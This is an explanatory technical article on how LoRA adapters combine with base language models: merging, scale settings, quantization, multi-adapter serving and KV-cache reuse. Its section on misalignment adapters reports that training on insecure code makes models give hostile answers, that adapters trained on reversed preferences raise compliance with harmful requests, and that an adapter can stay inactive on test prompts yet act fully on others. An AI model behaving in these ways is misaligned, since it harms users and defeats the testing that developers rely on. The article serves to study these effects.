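# Combining a base generative model with a separately trained adapter at inference time

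## The base model, the adapter and the places where they can be combined

An adapter is a small set of trained weights that changes what a large generative model, called the base model, does. The base model's own weights do not change during or after the adapter's training. Developers use adapters to give a model a new skill or a house style, or to make it refuse dangerous requests more reliably, without retraining the whole model. Because the adapter and the base model remain separate sets of weights, whoever runs the model must choose between quite different ways of combining them.

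Here, "base model" means whatever model the adapter attaches to, which may well be a chat model that has already had instruction and safety training. Some textbooks use the term only for a model that has only had its initial training on predicting text.

Adapters are appealing mostly because they take up little storage. The usual way to specialise a model is fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so it produces a second model as big as the first. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) calculated the storage needed for 100 specialised versions of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. Fully fine-tuned copies would take about 35 terabytes, while one copy of the base model plus 100 adapters of 35 megabytes each would take roughly 354 gigabytes.

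### From a text to the next token

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes one raw score, a logit, for every token in that vocabulary. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities are all positive and sum to one.

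*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The last two columns show the effect of temperature, a number by which the system divides every logit before the softmax.

| Next word | Logit | Probability | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
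| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The system still has to pick one token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable one, here "all", so the same input always gives the same text. Sampling draws a token at random, weighted by probability, so "that" would be drawn about once in twelve tries. Jurafsky and Martin point out that greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive, while plain sampling picks odd words too often because the many improbable tokens together make up a sizeable share of the probability. Sampling at a fairly low temperature is a common compromise.

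The system appends each chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text until the model produces an end marker. An early choice therefore affects everything after it. Suppose an adapter raised the logit of "the" in the table by 0.31 and changed nothing else. The probability of "the" would rise only from 0.33 to 0.40, but "the" would now be narrowly ahead of "all", so a greedy decoder would pick it and produce a different sentence.

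Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each of many denoising steps, guided by the user's prompt, until a picture remains. Like a language model, a diffusion model has weight matrices that an adapter can change, but it does not produce next-token probabilities.

### What a LoRA adapter adds

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each contain several large weight matrices. Some of these matrices belong to attention, which lets each position in the text draw on other positions. Others belong to the MLP blocks, which process each position separately.

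Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the adapter that Hu and colleagues introduced at Microsoft in 2021, and it is still the leading kind. Where the base model multiplies an input x by a weight matrix W, LoRA leaves W frozen and adds a second path beside it:

output = W x + s B A x

The wide matrix A reduces x, which may have thousands of entries, to r numbers. The tall matrix B then expands those r numbers to the size of the layer's output. The number r is the rank of the adapter, and s is its scale. At the start of training, A holds random values and B holds only zeros, so the second path contributes nothing and the model behaves exactly like the base model. Training then adjusts only A and B.

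Conventions for the scale s differ. Hu and colleagues multiply B A by a constant α/r during training, where the developer chooses α. The formula above treats that constant as already part of B, so s = 1 always means the adapter as trained and s = 0 means the base model.

A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, A and B each contain 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers, so training adjusts 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% as many as W contains. The product B A is still a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so the weight change, which is B A multiplied by s, has the same shape as W. However, for any input x, the weight change can only move the output along some combination of the same 16 directions.

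The evidence that so few directions suffice is empirical. On WikiSQL, a test of turning questions into database queries, GPT-3 reached 73.4% accuracy with rank-1 adapters on two kinds of attention matrix and 73.5% with rank-64 adapters. Results varied by about half a point between runs. Hu and colleagues did not expect a low rank to suffice for every task. They thought retraining the entire model could certainly beat a low-rank adapter on a task in a different language from the one the model had mostly learned from.

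"LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models" also measures the size of the weight change, using the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of all squared entries). For one attention query matrix in GPT-3, the original matrix had a norm of 61.95 and the rank-4 weight change had a norm of 6.91, about a ninth as large. But the part of the original matrix that lay along the four directions of the change had a norm of only 0.32. The adapter was therefore small relative to the whole matrix but more than twenty times as strong as the base model in the directions where it acted, so a small file or a small norm is poor evidence of a small change in behaviour.

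Practice has changed somewhat since 2021, when the original experiments adapted only attention matrices. *LoRA Without Regret*, which reports experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, found that adapters on the MLP matrices did clearly better than adapters on attention, even with about the same number of trained parameters. With adapters on all layers, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind once the data exceeded what the adapter could store. In reinforcement learning, where the model learns from a reward for each attempt instead of from example texts, even rank 1 was enough. Thinking Machines explain this with a rough count. If each attempt is marked right or wrong, it supplies one bit, so 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts each supply 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for the eight-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-8B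 already has 3 million parameters. Adapters are not always tiny. A rank-256 adapter on all layers of the same model has 0.70 billion parameters, close to nine per cent of the base model's total.

LoRA and full fine-tuning can produce models that score the same on a benchmark but have different weights. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) compared the weight matrices from the two methods using singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into directions and the strength of each, and found that their structures were very different.

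### How far apart two models are

To say anything exact about a combination, one needs a measure of how much the adapted model (the base model with one adapter attached at scale 1) differs from the base model. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence between their probabilities. For two distributions P and Q over the same tokens it is

KL(P‖Q) = sum over all tokens of P(token) × ln( P(token) / Q(token) )

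Suppose the next token can only be "yes" or "no". The base model gives 0.5 to each, and the adapted model gives 0.9 to "yes" and 0.1 to "no". The KL divergence of the adapted model from the base model is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), which is 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37. The divergence of the base model from the adapted model is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. Because the two values differ, any statement about KL divergence has to say which model comes first. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. It has no upper limit, and it is infinite if the second model gives probability zero to a token that the first can produce.

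The divergence can be read as the average evidence, on a logarithmic scale, that a token drawn from P gives for having come from P rather than Q. This evidence adds up over a text. If two models differ by 0.01 at each token, which nobody would notice in a single word, they differ by 5 over an answer of 500 tokens. A guarantee that limits the divergence per token is therefore much weaker than one that sets the same limit for the whole answer.

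### Where the combination can happen

An operator can merge a LoRA adapter into the base model by computing W + s B A once, storing the result in place of W and discarding the adapter. This works because the weight change has the same shape as W and LoRA's second path is plain matrix multiplication. A hospital, for example, might merge an adapter trained on discharge letters into its language model and install the result on every ward as a single file. The older adapters that Hu and colleagues compared with LoRA insert extra layers into the network, which can't be merged into W. In their timing test on GPT-2 medium, with one short text at a time, these layers made each pass through the model 21% to 30% slower.

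An operator can also keep the adapter separate from the base weights and choose which model to use for each request. A company's server might answer questions about contracts with a legal adapter attached and everything else with the base model alone. Thinking Machines notes that current serving software such as vLLM and SGLang keeps many adapters in memory and handles requests for different ones in the same batch. This is awkward with merged weights, because W then contains the same adapter for every request in the batch.

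A system can switch the adapter on or off partway through an answer. For example, it could use the base model to write an explanation in English, switch the adapter on where a database query begins, and switch it off afterwards. When writing the query, the adapted model continues text that the base model wrote. It may even continue from the base model's KV cache, the intermediate results (keys and values) that a transformer stores for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them.

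Blending runs the base model and the adapted model on the same text and averages their output probabilities. In the yes-or-no case above, an equal average gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, and the system draws the next token from the averaged distribution. Averaging the logits instead would give 0.75. Either method requires two passes per token, one through each model.

There are more options with several adapters. The simplest is to add up all the weight changes layer by layer, each with its own multiplier. *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (2026) uses this sum by default, with every multiplier set to 1. The alternatives include thinning out the changes, resolving sign conflicts between them, and keeping the adapters separate behind a router, which selects the ones to use for a given input. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026)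 describes the aim as integrating complementary skills from different tasks. *Pause Recycling LoRAs and Prioritize Mechanisms to Uncover Limits and Effectiveness* (Chen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a personnel department that needs an employee's tax rate. The rate depends on whom the employee is married to and where the spouse lives, but those facts may sit in separate systems that the department is not allowed to pool. One could train an adapter on each and hope that the two together can answer a question that neither can answer alone.

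All of these arrangements raise the question of what a developer can infer about the combination from how the base model and the adapted model each behave.

Knowing how two models behave separately may not be enough to predict what they produce together. Suppose one model always replies "turn left" and another always replies "go right", and a system takes the first word from the first model and the second word from the second. The second model must then continue from "turn", a word it would never have written itself, so even thousands of its own replies would not show what comes next. The system could well reply "turn right", which neither model ever does by itself.

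Someone who knew both models' probabilities after every possible text could calculate how any blend of their outputs would behave. They still couldn't calculate how the base model would behave with the adapter merged in at half scale, because the half-strength change passes through all the network's non-linear steps before it reaches the logits. Developers never have such complete knowledge, and instead have something more like a refusal rate over a few hundred test prompts, measured on each model separately.

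## Adding one adapter to the weights

With a single adapter, the base model and the adapter form one network that runs once per token. The operator chooses whether to merge the weight change into the base weights and what scale to give it. Merging would not affect the output in exact arithmetic, and in practice it often has little effect unless the base model stores its weights at very low precision. The scale matters much more, and the model's behaviour does not change in proportion to it.

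### Merged and unmerged computation

In this example, a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and its weight matrix W has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1). A rank-1 adapter consists of the row A = (1, −1) and the column B = (0.5, 2), with a scale of 1. The input x is (3, 1).

If the adapter stays separate, the layer computes W x = (5, 1) on one path. On the second path, A reduces x to 3 − 1 = 2, and B expands that to (1, 4). The sum is (6, 5). To merge the adapter, the operator computes BA before any input arrives and adds it to W. BA has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (2, −2), so the merged matrix has rows (1.5, 1.5) and (2, −1). Multiplying it by x gives (6, 5) again.

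Merging the adapter into the weights gives the same output as computing it separately for any matrices, because (W + s B A) x = W x + s B (A x). The whole model's logits are also the same, because both versions start from the same text and each layer passes the same output to the next. The two versions differ only in the amount of computation. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with a rank-16 adapter, the separate path needs less than 1% more multiplications than the merged version.

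*Open Vision Banana* (2026), which deals with adapters for image tasks, includes a related check. It rewrote weighted sums of several adapters as one larger adapter, still separate from the base weights. On the three layers examined, the result differed from the directly computed sum by at most about 0.000000004. A single adapter put through the same procedure got exactly its original scores on the first 100 images of a depth-estimation test. Algebraic rewrites of this kind introduce little numerical error at 32-bit precision, but most deployed models use fewer bits.

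### Rounding and quantized base models

Many large models use the 16-bit format bfloat16, which keeps about eight binary digits of each number, so the next number it can store after 1 is about 1.0078. If an operator adds a change of 0.003 to a weight of 1 and saves the result in bfloat16, the saved weight is 1 and the adapter's change to it is lost. If the adapter is kept separate, A and B still hold the change. The hardware also rounds when it adds the base and adapter outputs, but that error varies with the input, while merging leaves a fixed error in the weights.

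The norms that Hu and colleagues measured for GPT-3 allow a rough estimate of how much rounding affects a merged adapter. Their query matrix has 12,288 rows and columns, so the norms correspond to a typical entry of about 0.005 and a typical change of about 0.00056. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers near 0.005 are about 0.00003 apart, so rounding shifts a typical entry by at most 0.000015, under 3% of the adapter's change. Merging at 16 bits should therefore be fairly harmless for an adapter of that strength, but it would erase much of an adapter whose changes were a hundred times smaller.

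Quantization makes the problem far worse. To save memory, a quantized model stores each weight as one of a few permitted levels, often with 4 bits per weight. Suppose a simple 4-bit scheme uses 15 evenly spaced levels, from −7 steps to +7 steps, and sets the step so that the largest weight in a small block just fits. If that largest weight is three times the typical one in the GPT-3 matrix, the step is about 0.0022, and the typical change of 0.00056 is only a quarter of a step. Because each base weight is already on a level, rounding removes any change smaller than half a step. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 19 in 20 of them are lost, and the rest become a full step, roughly four times the typical change. Real 4-bit formats space their levels unevenly, and merging software may recompute the step for each block, so the fraction lost in a real model would differ, but the adapter's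 changes are clearly similar in size to the rounding errors.

An operator can avoid this by keeping the adapter separate, in 16 bits, on top of the 4-bit base model. Converting the base weights back to 16 bits before merging and keeping the result in that format also works, but it loses the memory saving. Merging into the original, unquantized weights is risky if the adapter was trained on the quantized ones, because it may have learned to compensate for quantization errors that the original weights don't have.

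The algebra doesn't establish whether a particular merged file behaves like the separate base model and adapter, so it makes sense to test the file people will run. *Open Vision Banana* does this for its released merged model, scoring it as a standalone bfloat16 model instead of as a 32-bit adapter.

### The scale as a dial

While the adapter stays separate, an operator can change s at any time without further training. Values between 0 and 1 interpolate between the base model's weights and the adapted model's, and values above 1 extrapolate past the adapted model. *Reasoning-Oriented Post-Training and Inference-Time LoRA Rescaling for Audio-Dependent Question Answering* (2026) describes this for models that answer questions about recordings, where only the constant α changes in the weights W + (α/r) B A.

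Users can adjust the strength of an unmerged LoRA adapter if the serving software exposes that setting, but the strength is fixed once the adapter is merged into the weights. *LARA* (2026), which proposes a different adapter that adds corrections to the signal passing between layers, lists adjustable strength as an advantage over LoRA because it considers the magnitude of a LoRA update fixed whether the update is merged or applied.

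Setting the scale s to 0 removes the adapter, while a negative scale subtracts it from the base weights. Setting s to −1 produces a model that nobody trained, with weights as far from the base as the adapted model's at s = 1, but in the opposite direction. The idea of subtracting a weight change comes from task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2022. They subtracted a base model's weights from a fine-tuned model's and treated the difference as something they could add to a model or subtract from it. Zhang and colleagues applied similar arithmetic to adapters in 2023. The hope is that if adding a weight change makes a model ruder, subtracting it will make the model more polite.

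Training does not directly support that hope, because it adjusts A and B to reduce only the error measured at s = 1. The model's behavior at other values of s, such as 0.5, 2 or −1, is a by-product of that training.

The scale setting is also easy to misread, because adapters set to scale 1 can have very different built-in multipliers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) trains one adapter at rank 1 with α = 256 and another at rank 32 with α = 64. Under the usual α/r rule, their multipliers are 256 and 2. Some developers instead divide α by the square root of the rank, a variant called rank-stabilised LoRA. The adapters in *Open Vision Banana* use this rule with rank 64 and a multiplier of 8, which implies α = 64. Software that applied the usual rule to them would use a multiplier of 1 and run them at an eighth of their trained strength.

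Another error can arise because the adapter's weight change is the product of two matrices, A and B. Halving both gives a quarter of the change, and flipping the sign of both leaves it the same because the two minus signs cancel. *Mostly Reading* (2026), a study of adapters that each store the contents of one document, reports an average of 32 adapters in which this type of error reduced each one's own change to 1/1,024 of its trained size instead of 1/32. Version 0.18.1 of the widely used PEFT library avoids squaring the scale in its linear combination by multiplying each matrix by the scale's square root.

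### Why half an adapter can have no effect

Even with the right number on the dial, the effect need not be proportional. Consider one unit in an MLP block that outputs zero whenever the sum reaching it is negative. For some prompt, the base weights contribute −1 and the adapter contributes 1.6 at full scale, so

output = max(0, −1 + 1.6 s)

| Scale s | Sum reaching the unit | Output |
|---|---|---|
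| −1 | −2.6 | 0 |
| 0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

At s = 0.5 the output is still 0, and it rises above zero only once s passes 0.625. Doubling the scale from 1 to 2 then multiplies the output by 3.7. Subtracting the adapter does nothing here, because the output was already zero without it. On another prompt, where the base weights contributed +1, subtracting it would cut the output from 1 to 0. Moving s from 0 to 0.01 also changes nothing, so a test that small would wrongly suggest that the adapter has no influence on this unit. Many newer models use smoother functions, but these also have a nearly flat region and a steep one.

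Even without thresholds, a network with several layers can respond nonlinearly to the adapter's scale. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) notes that summing adapters is linear in the weights, but the cumulative effect is nonlinear because the network has many layers. Suppose two successive layers each multiply their input by 1 + s, where s is the adapter's scale. Their combined factor is (1 + s)², which is 1 at s = 0, 2.25 at s = 0.5 and 4 at s = 1, so half the scale gives 42% of the full change. At s = −2 the factor is 1 again, so subtracting the adapter at double strength would leave this output the same as in the base model.

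Choosing the next token adds another nonlinearity to the effect of the adapter's scale, s. Suppose a model can begin its answer only with a refusal or with compliance, the refusal's logit starts 4 below the logit for compliance, and the adapter raises the refusal's logit by 8s. The probability of refusing is then 2% at s = 0, 12% at 0.25, 50% at 0.5, 88% at 0.75 and 98% at 1. A greedy decoder would go from never refusing to always refusing at s = 0.5. Averaging two models' logits instead of changing weights doesn't remove this nonlinearity. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) found in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* that the amount of written reasoning changed markedly around the halfway point of such an average.

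A real model has many units, each with its own threshold for each prompt. Averaging over many prompts may turn the jumps into a smooth curve, which is probably why measured curves often look smoother than the curve for a single unit. For the same reason, a smooth average is a poor guide to any one answer.

### Personality adapters at different scales

The most encouraging measurements come from attempts to set a model's personality. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) fine-tuned ten versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each on 10,000 dialogues showing a high or low level of one of the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They subtracted the original model's weights from each version's and added the difference to the original at 20 scales from 0.1 to 2.0, which made 200 models. The models answered a 44-item personality questionnaire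 in interview form, and a GPT model scored the answers from 1 to 5.

The correlation between the scale and the trait score was above 0.9. Agreeableness ranged from 1.1 to 4.9, compared with 4.24 for the unmodified model. Traits kept getting stronger beyond s = 1, and scores on a separate instruction-following test stayed stable.

A correlation above 0.9 is weaker evidence of proportionality than it appears. Over the same 20 scales, the output of the single unit above has a correlation of 0.97 with s, even though it is zero at the first six settings. A high correlation shows that the trait moves in the intended direction as s increases, but someone who needs half the effect still has to measure which value of s produces it. The questionnaire also can't measure increases beyond its maximum score of 5.0, which the fully trained high-openness model reached.

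Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2026) did the experiment with actual LoRA adapters in *Persona Cartography*. They trained a rank-64 amplifier and a rank-64 suppressor for each of the five traits on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also repeated parts of the work on Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with up to 32 billion weights. Each of the ten adapters changed its target trait more than any other trait.

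Subtracting an adapter also worked. Gemma-3-27B-IT tends to give increasingly desperate replies when a task turns out to be impossible. Multiplying the neuroticism amplifier by −1 affected this frustration in a similar way to the adapter trained to suppress neuroticism, and multiplying the suppressor by −1 had a similar effect to the amplifier. This is less surprising given that every amplifier pointed partly away from its matching suppressor in weight space. The result may not extend to skills such as writing database queries, which lack the natural opposite that a personality trait has.

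An adapter can also change the model's behaviour in ways nobody intended. Baines and colleagues used the same procedure to train a control adapter that was meant to leave all five traits unchanged. It still changed how often the model apologised when a user wrongly accused it of a mistake, by almost as much as the agreeableness amplifier did. A negative scale reverses such side effects along with the intended trait, and a scale of 2 doubles the weight changes behind both.

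Setting adapter scales too high can reduce a model's general ability. When the researchers attached five adapters to the Llama model, one per trait, accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU became much more likely to fall once the scales added up to more than about 2. The loss varied with the adapters involved and was much smaller in larger models. The researchers also asked a small model trained only on text from before 1930 how to resist returning to a distracting place or habit, while varying the scale of an adapter that suppresses conscientiousness. At scale 0, the answer recommends finding a "counter-attraction". At 1, it gives shorter advice about pleasant surroundings and company. At 1.5, it is a long first-person complaint about being disturbed. At 2, the whole answer is "by not going back." One prompt is weak evidence, but here raising the scale from 1 to 2 did more than amplify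 the change seen between 0 and 1.

How a trait is measured can matter as much as the adapter's scale. *Personality in weight space*, an unreviewed project site, reports on 134 trait adapters for Qwen3.5-4B. Across 100 of the traits, the adapters' questionnaire scores barely matched a blind judge's ratings of the models' ordinary answers, with correlations of 0.40 for extraversion, 0.04 for openness and −0.15 for agreeableness. The site also tested adding personality directions to the weights. A "warmth" direction raised judged agreeableness by about 1.8 points on a seven-point scale for each adapter's worth of weight change, while a "fearful withdrawal" direction moved all five traits by about the same amount. About 59% of the answers in the project's collection hit the length limit mid-sentence, which is another reason to treat the numbers as provisional.

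Some developers no longer rely on s alone to control the strength of a trait. *Fusian* (2026) picks ten stable adapters from a library and trains a small network to set the mixture that gives a requested level of the trait. The use of this more complex method suggests that trait strength doesn't simply follow s.

In less favourable conditions, an adapter's effect may not rise steadily with its scale. *DART* (2026) moved adapters from one video model to a faster version that makes each clip in a few steps, and measured how much of their function survived. The score, defined as 0 without the adapter, was 0.03 at scale 0.1, 0.07 at 0.25, 0.004 at 0.5, 0.12 at 0.75 and −0.46 at full scale. Testing only 0.25 and 0.75 would have suggested a steady rise, with the best result at full scale. Using adapters on a model they were not trained for is harder than the case an operator normally faces.

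### Misalignment adapters

The curves that matter for safety are those for harmful behaviour introduced by an adapter. Emergent misalignment is the finding that narrow training on bad examples can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. In the original case, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security holes, and the models then gave hostile or dangerous answers to ordinary questions.

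Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning. They then asked each model eight open questions unrelated to code, generally collecting 800 answers per model. A judge model rated 3.4% of the answers both coherent and misaligned after LoRA at low ranks, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning on the same data. They attribute the higher rate with LoRA to the limited capacity of a low-rank change, not to the size of the weight change.

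Running such an adapter at half scale would not necessarily halve the rate from 3.4% to 1.7%. Drake and Eberstadt compare ranks and training methods, and changing the rank means training a different adapter, so their results can't be used to predict the rate for a finished adapter at half scale. The rate could fall to almost nothing, as with the threshold unit, or stay close to its full value over part of the range, as in the logit example. A low rate is also hard to measure. If none of 800 answers is misaligned, the true rate could still be nearly 0.4%, which is up to about 4,000 misaligned answers a day for a service that gives a million.

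Measurements at high adapter scales can also be misleading because an automatic safety judge may mark incoherent text as unsafe. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) built some adapters by writing steering directions, derived from a model's internal activity, directly into LoRA matrices. At every strength he tried, all of these adapters made the model produce repetitive nonsense. The judge marked this text as unsafe, so the measured harm rate rose even though the model wasn't complying. A sharp rise in "harm" at a scale of 2 or 3 could have the same cause, so a plot of harm against scale needs a separate measure of coherence.

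### What a bound on the weight change guarantees

There is one firm guarantee about the dial, and it concerns a single layer. If σ is the largest singular value of B A (the most by which that matrix can stretch any input), then for the same input x

length of (s B A x) ≤ |s| × σ × length of x

The bound comes from splitting B A into r input directions, each with its own strength. The adapter multiplies the component of x along each input direction by that direction's strength and sends the result along a matching output direction. The output directions are perpendicular, so the squared length of the total is the sum of the squared lengths of the pieces. No strength exceeds σ, and the components of x together can't be longer than x, so the layer's output moves by at most sσ times the length of x. With σ = 0.5 and an input of length 10, that is at most 5 at s = 1 and at most 2.5 at s = 0.5.

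The change can also be zero, which happens when an input is at right angles to all the adapter's input directions. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) relies on this fact to search image adapters for content that their publishers didn't mention. For a rank-16 adapter on a layer with 4,096 inputs, an input pointing in a random direction would typically get a response of at most about a sixteenth of the bound. Real inputs aren't random, and training tends to pick directions that matter for its examples. Still, the same adapter can be almost inactive on a hundred test prompts and act at full strength on the next one.

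Extending the bound to the whole model is possible in principle, but the result is too loose to be very useful. If each of 30 later layers can at most double a difference, the bound after the last layer is about a billion times the bound at the start. Even a tight bound on the logits wouldn't show which answers change, because a small shift can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied.

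Paul's other adapters show that weight changes of the same size can produce different behaviour. He trained rank-8 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on human preference data with the preferences reversed, so that the model learned to favour the answers people had rejected. One group learned from reversed judgements about harmlessness and another from reversed judgements about helpfulness, with all other settings equal. In a pilot with six adapters, the two kinds had identical magnitude profiles after the same number of training steps and differed only in the shape and direction of the change. On 330 harmful requests, the harmlessness group complied 26.6% of the time on average, the helpfulness group 15.3%, and adapters trained on ordinary good answers 11.2%. The groups were small, with eight, six and ten adapters respectively, but the ordering was the same with a second judge model. A limit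 on the size of the weight change would have excluded both kinds of reversed adapter or neither.

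## Serving the base model and its adapters as separate models

A developer who has tested a base model and several adapted models can serve them all without creating any new mixture by sending each request to either the base model or one adapted model. A single server can hold hundreds of adapted models because they all use the same copy of the base weights. If requests share only those weights, each user gets a model that the developer tested, apart from small rounding differences. Operators have good reason to share more than the weights, though, because reprocessing the same long text for every adapter is slow.

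### One copy of the base weights, many adapters

A server handles a request in two stages. During prefill it runs the whole prompt through the model at once, and during decoding it produces the answer one token at a time. Decoding a single request leaves much of the GPU (the processor that runs the model) idle, so servers group requests into batches. In *Punica*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) found that increasing the batch from 1 request to 32 lengthened a decoding step from 11 to 13 milliseconds for short texts and from 17 to 34 for longer ones. Each step therefore produced 32 times as many tokens in at most twice the time.

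Ordinary batching works only when all the requests use the same weights. Punica, the serving system described in that paper, gets round this by splitting the work of each layer in two. For request i with its own adapter, the layer computes

output_i = W x_i + s_i B_i A_i x_i

The server computes W x for all the requests in one multiplication. A specialised GPU routine then computes the adapter terms, grouping requests that use the same adapter, and adds each term to the W x for its request.

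The table below shows this for three requests and the small layer used earlier, where W has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1). All three requests have the input (3, 1). Adapter 1 is from the earlier example, and adapter 2 has A = (0, 1) and B = (2, 0).

| Request | Shared part W x | Adapter part | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | (5, 1) | (0, 0) | (5, 1) |
| Adapter 1 | (5, 1) | (1, 4) | (6, 5) |
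| Adapter 2 | (5, 1) | (2, 0) | (7, 1) |

In tests on Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion weights, Punica achieved 12 times the throughput of existing serving systems on the same GPUs and added 2 milliseconds per token. Batches with many different adapters ran about as fast as batches with only one. An adapter is about 1% of the size of the base model, so copying it to the GPU took around 2 milliseconds, while a decoding step took around 30. Punica loads a missing adapter while the GPU works on other requests, and the request that needs it joins the batch at the next step.

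S-LoRA, which Sheng and colleagues presented the same year, was a similar system designed to serve thousands of adapters at once. The approach is now routine, and vLLM's adapter code still contains a component called the "punica wrapper". According to vLLM's *LoRA Adapters*, a client puts the adapter's name in the request's model field. The server processes the request in parallel with requests for the base model and other adapters, up to a limit that the operator sets.

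### What the separation guarantees

Suppose a law firm has tested its contract adapter on 2,000 questions and now runs it on a server alongside someone else's adapter for writing horror stories. The horror adapter can't affect the firm's answers, because most operations in a transformer act on one token at a time, and attention combines only tokens from the same request. A request's values are correct when they enter the first layer, and each layer keeps them correct whatever else is in the batch, so the logits are correct too.

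The argument holds regardless of what either adapter has learned, but it requires exact arithmetic and one adapter for the whole request, so it doesn't cover routers that choose an adapter for each token. It also covers only the model's response to a given text, and the firm's 2,000 questions may not include anything like a conversation that passes from the contract adapter to the base model and back.

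GPUs round every sum, and the order in which they add numbers can depend on the batch size. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can occasionally change which token a greedy decoder picks. In *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*, Rajput (2026) had an adapter answer 120 maths problems normally and then again from a stored computation of its own prompt, which should make no difference. Two answers went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. Rajput did not trace the cause but considers the changes consistent with small numerical differences.

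Configuration errors are probably a bigger danger than rounding, and some produce no error message. vLLM lets an operator apply adapters to only certain kinds of matrix. This can save time, but users then get only part of an adapter that the developer tested whole. For models that accept sound and images, the operator can register a default adapter for each type of input. If a prompt contains both types, vLLM applies neither adapter, because it allows only one per prompt. With some adapters for mixture-of-experts models (which send each token through only some of their MLP blocks), a wrong setting for the file's layout loads the weights into the wrong places and produces nonsense output.

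According to the documentation for its request code, vLLM requires every adapter to have a unique number but does not currently enforce this. By default, the server loads an adapter only if its number is not already in use, so someone who submits a second adapter under the same number as the first may get answers from the first. If the second adapter was meant to make the model refuse dangerous requests, the answers to all other requests might still look normal. Sending a few prompts with known answers through the live server would catch many of these errors.

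A compressed adapter is generally an approximation of the original, so it needs its own test. *Compress then Serve* (2024), for example, inserts a further matrix between A and B as part of a scheme to fit thousands of adapters on a server. It used Punica's routine inside vLLM.

### Why a stored text belongs to one model

In each attention layer, the model computes three vectors from a token's current vector x: a query W_Q x, a key W_K x and a value W_V x. To process a new token, the layer compares the token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far. A softmax turns these comparisons into weights, and the layer outputs the weighted average of the values.

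Later tokens cannot influence earlier ones, so a token's key and value never change once the model has computed them. The server stores them in the KV cache and computes only the newest token's vectors at each step. The cache can be large. Rajput measured a 940-megabyte cache for 8,192 tokens on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model whose weights take up 3.5 gigabytes.

An adapter changes these vectors. If W in the table above were a value matrix, the base model would store (5, 1) for that token, and the model with adapter 1 would store (6, 5). Even an adapter that leaves the key and value matrices alone changes the vectors indirectly, because it changes a layer's output, which is the next layer's input. Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025) point out in *Activated LoRA* that switching exactly to an ordinary adapter therefore requires running the whole text through every layer again.

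Servers keep cached text after a request ends because many requests begin with the same document or instructions. Reusing it is exact when the model is the same, so the server must never confuse two models' caches. vLLM divides the text into blocks and labels each full block with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* lists what goes into the fingerprint:

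- the tokens in the block
- the fingerprint of the block before it, so that two blocks match only if all the preceding text matches too
- extra values such as the adapter's ID

For the base model, the adapter field is empty. The same contract therefore gets different fingerprints under the base model and the contract adapter, and the server processes it twice. An operator can also add a salt, a value that only one customer's requests carry, so that other customers can't tell from a fast response that somebody has already submitted a certain text. vLLM's default hash makes accidental matches extremely unlikely. According to vLLM's documentation, the faster alternatives carry a theoretical risk of such matches, which could leak private information between customers.

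This separation preserves the guarantee, but it takes a lot of computation when several adapters process the same text. If the base model answers a question about a long report and five adapters then check the answer, the server has to process the report six times.

### Activated LoRA

Greenewald and colleagues, who work at IBM, designed an adapter for which the base model's cache is correct by construction. It leaves the weights unchanged for the existing text and adds its weight change only from a certain token onwards. One of their adapters rates how confident the base model should be in an answer that it has just given. It works like this:

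1. The base model processes the conversation and writes its answer, and the server keeps the cache.
2. The server appends an invocation sequence, a short run of tokens that marks the start of the adapter's task. For the confidence rating it is a four-token marker containing the word "certainty".
3. From the first token of that sequence, the attention layers compute queries, keys and values with the adapted weights. All earlier tokens keep the keys and values that the base model gave them.
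4. The adapted model produces a digit from 0, meaning 5% confidence, to 9, meaning 95%.
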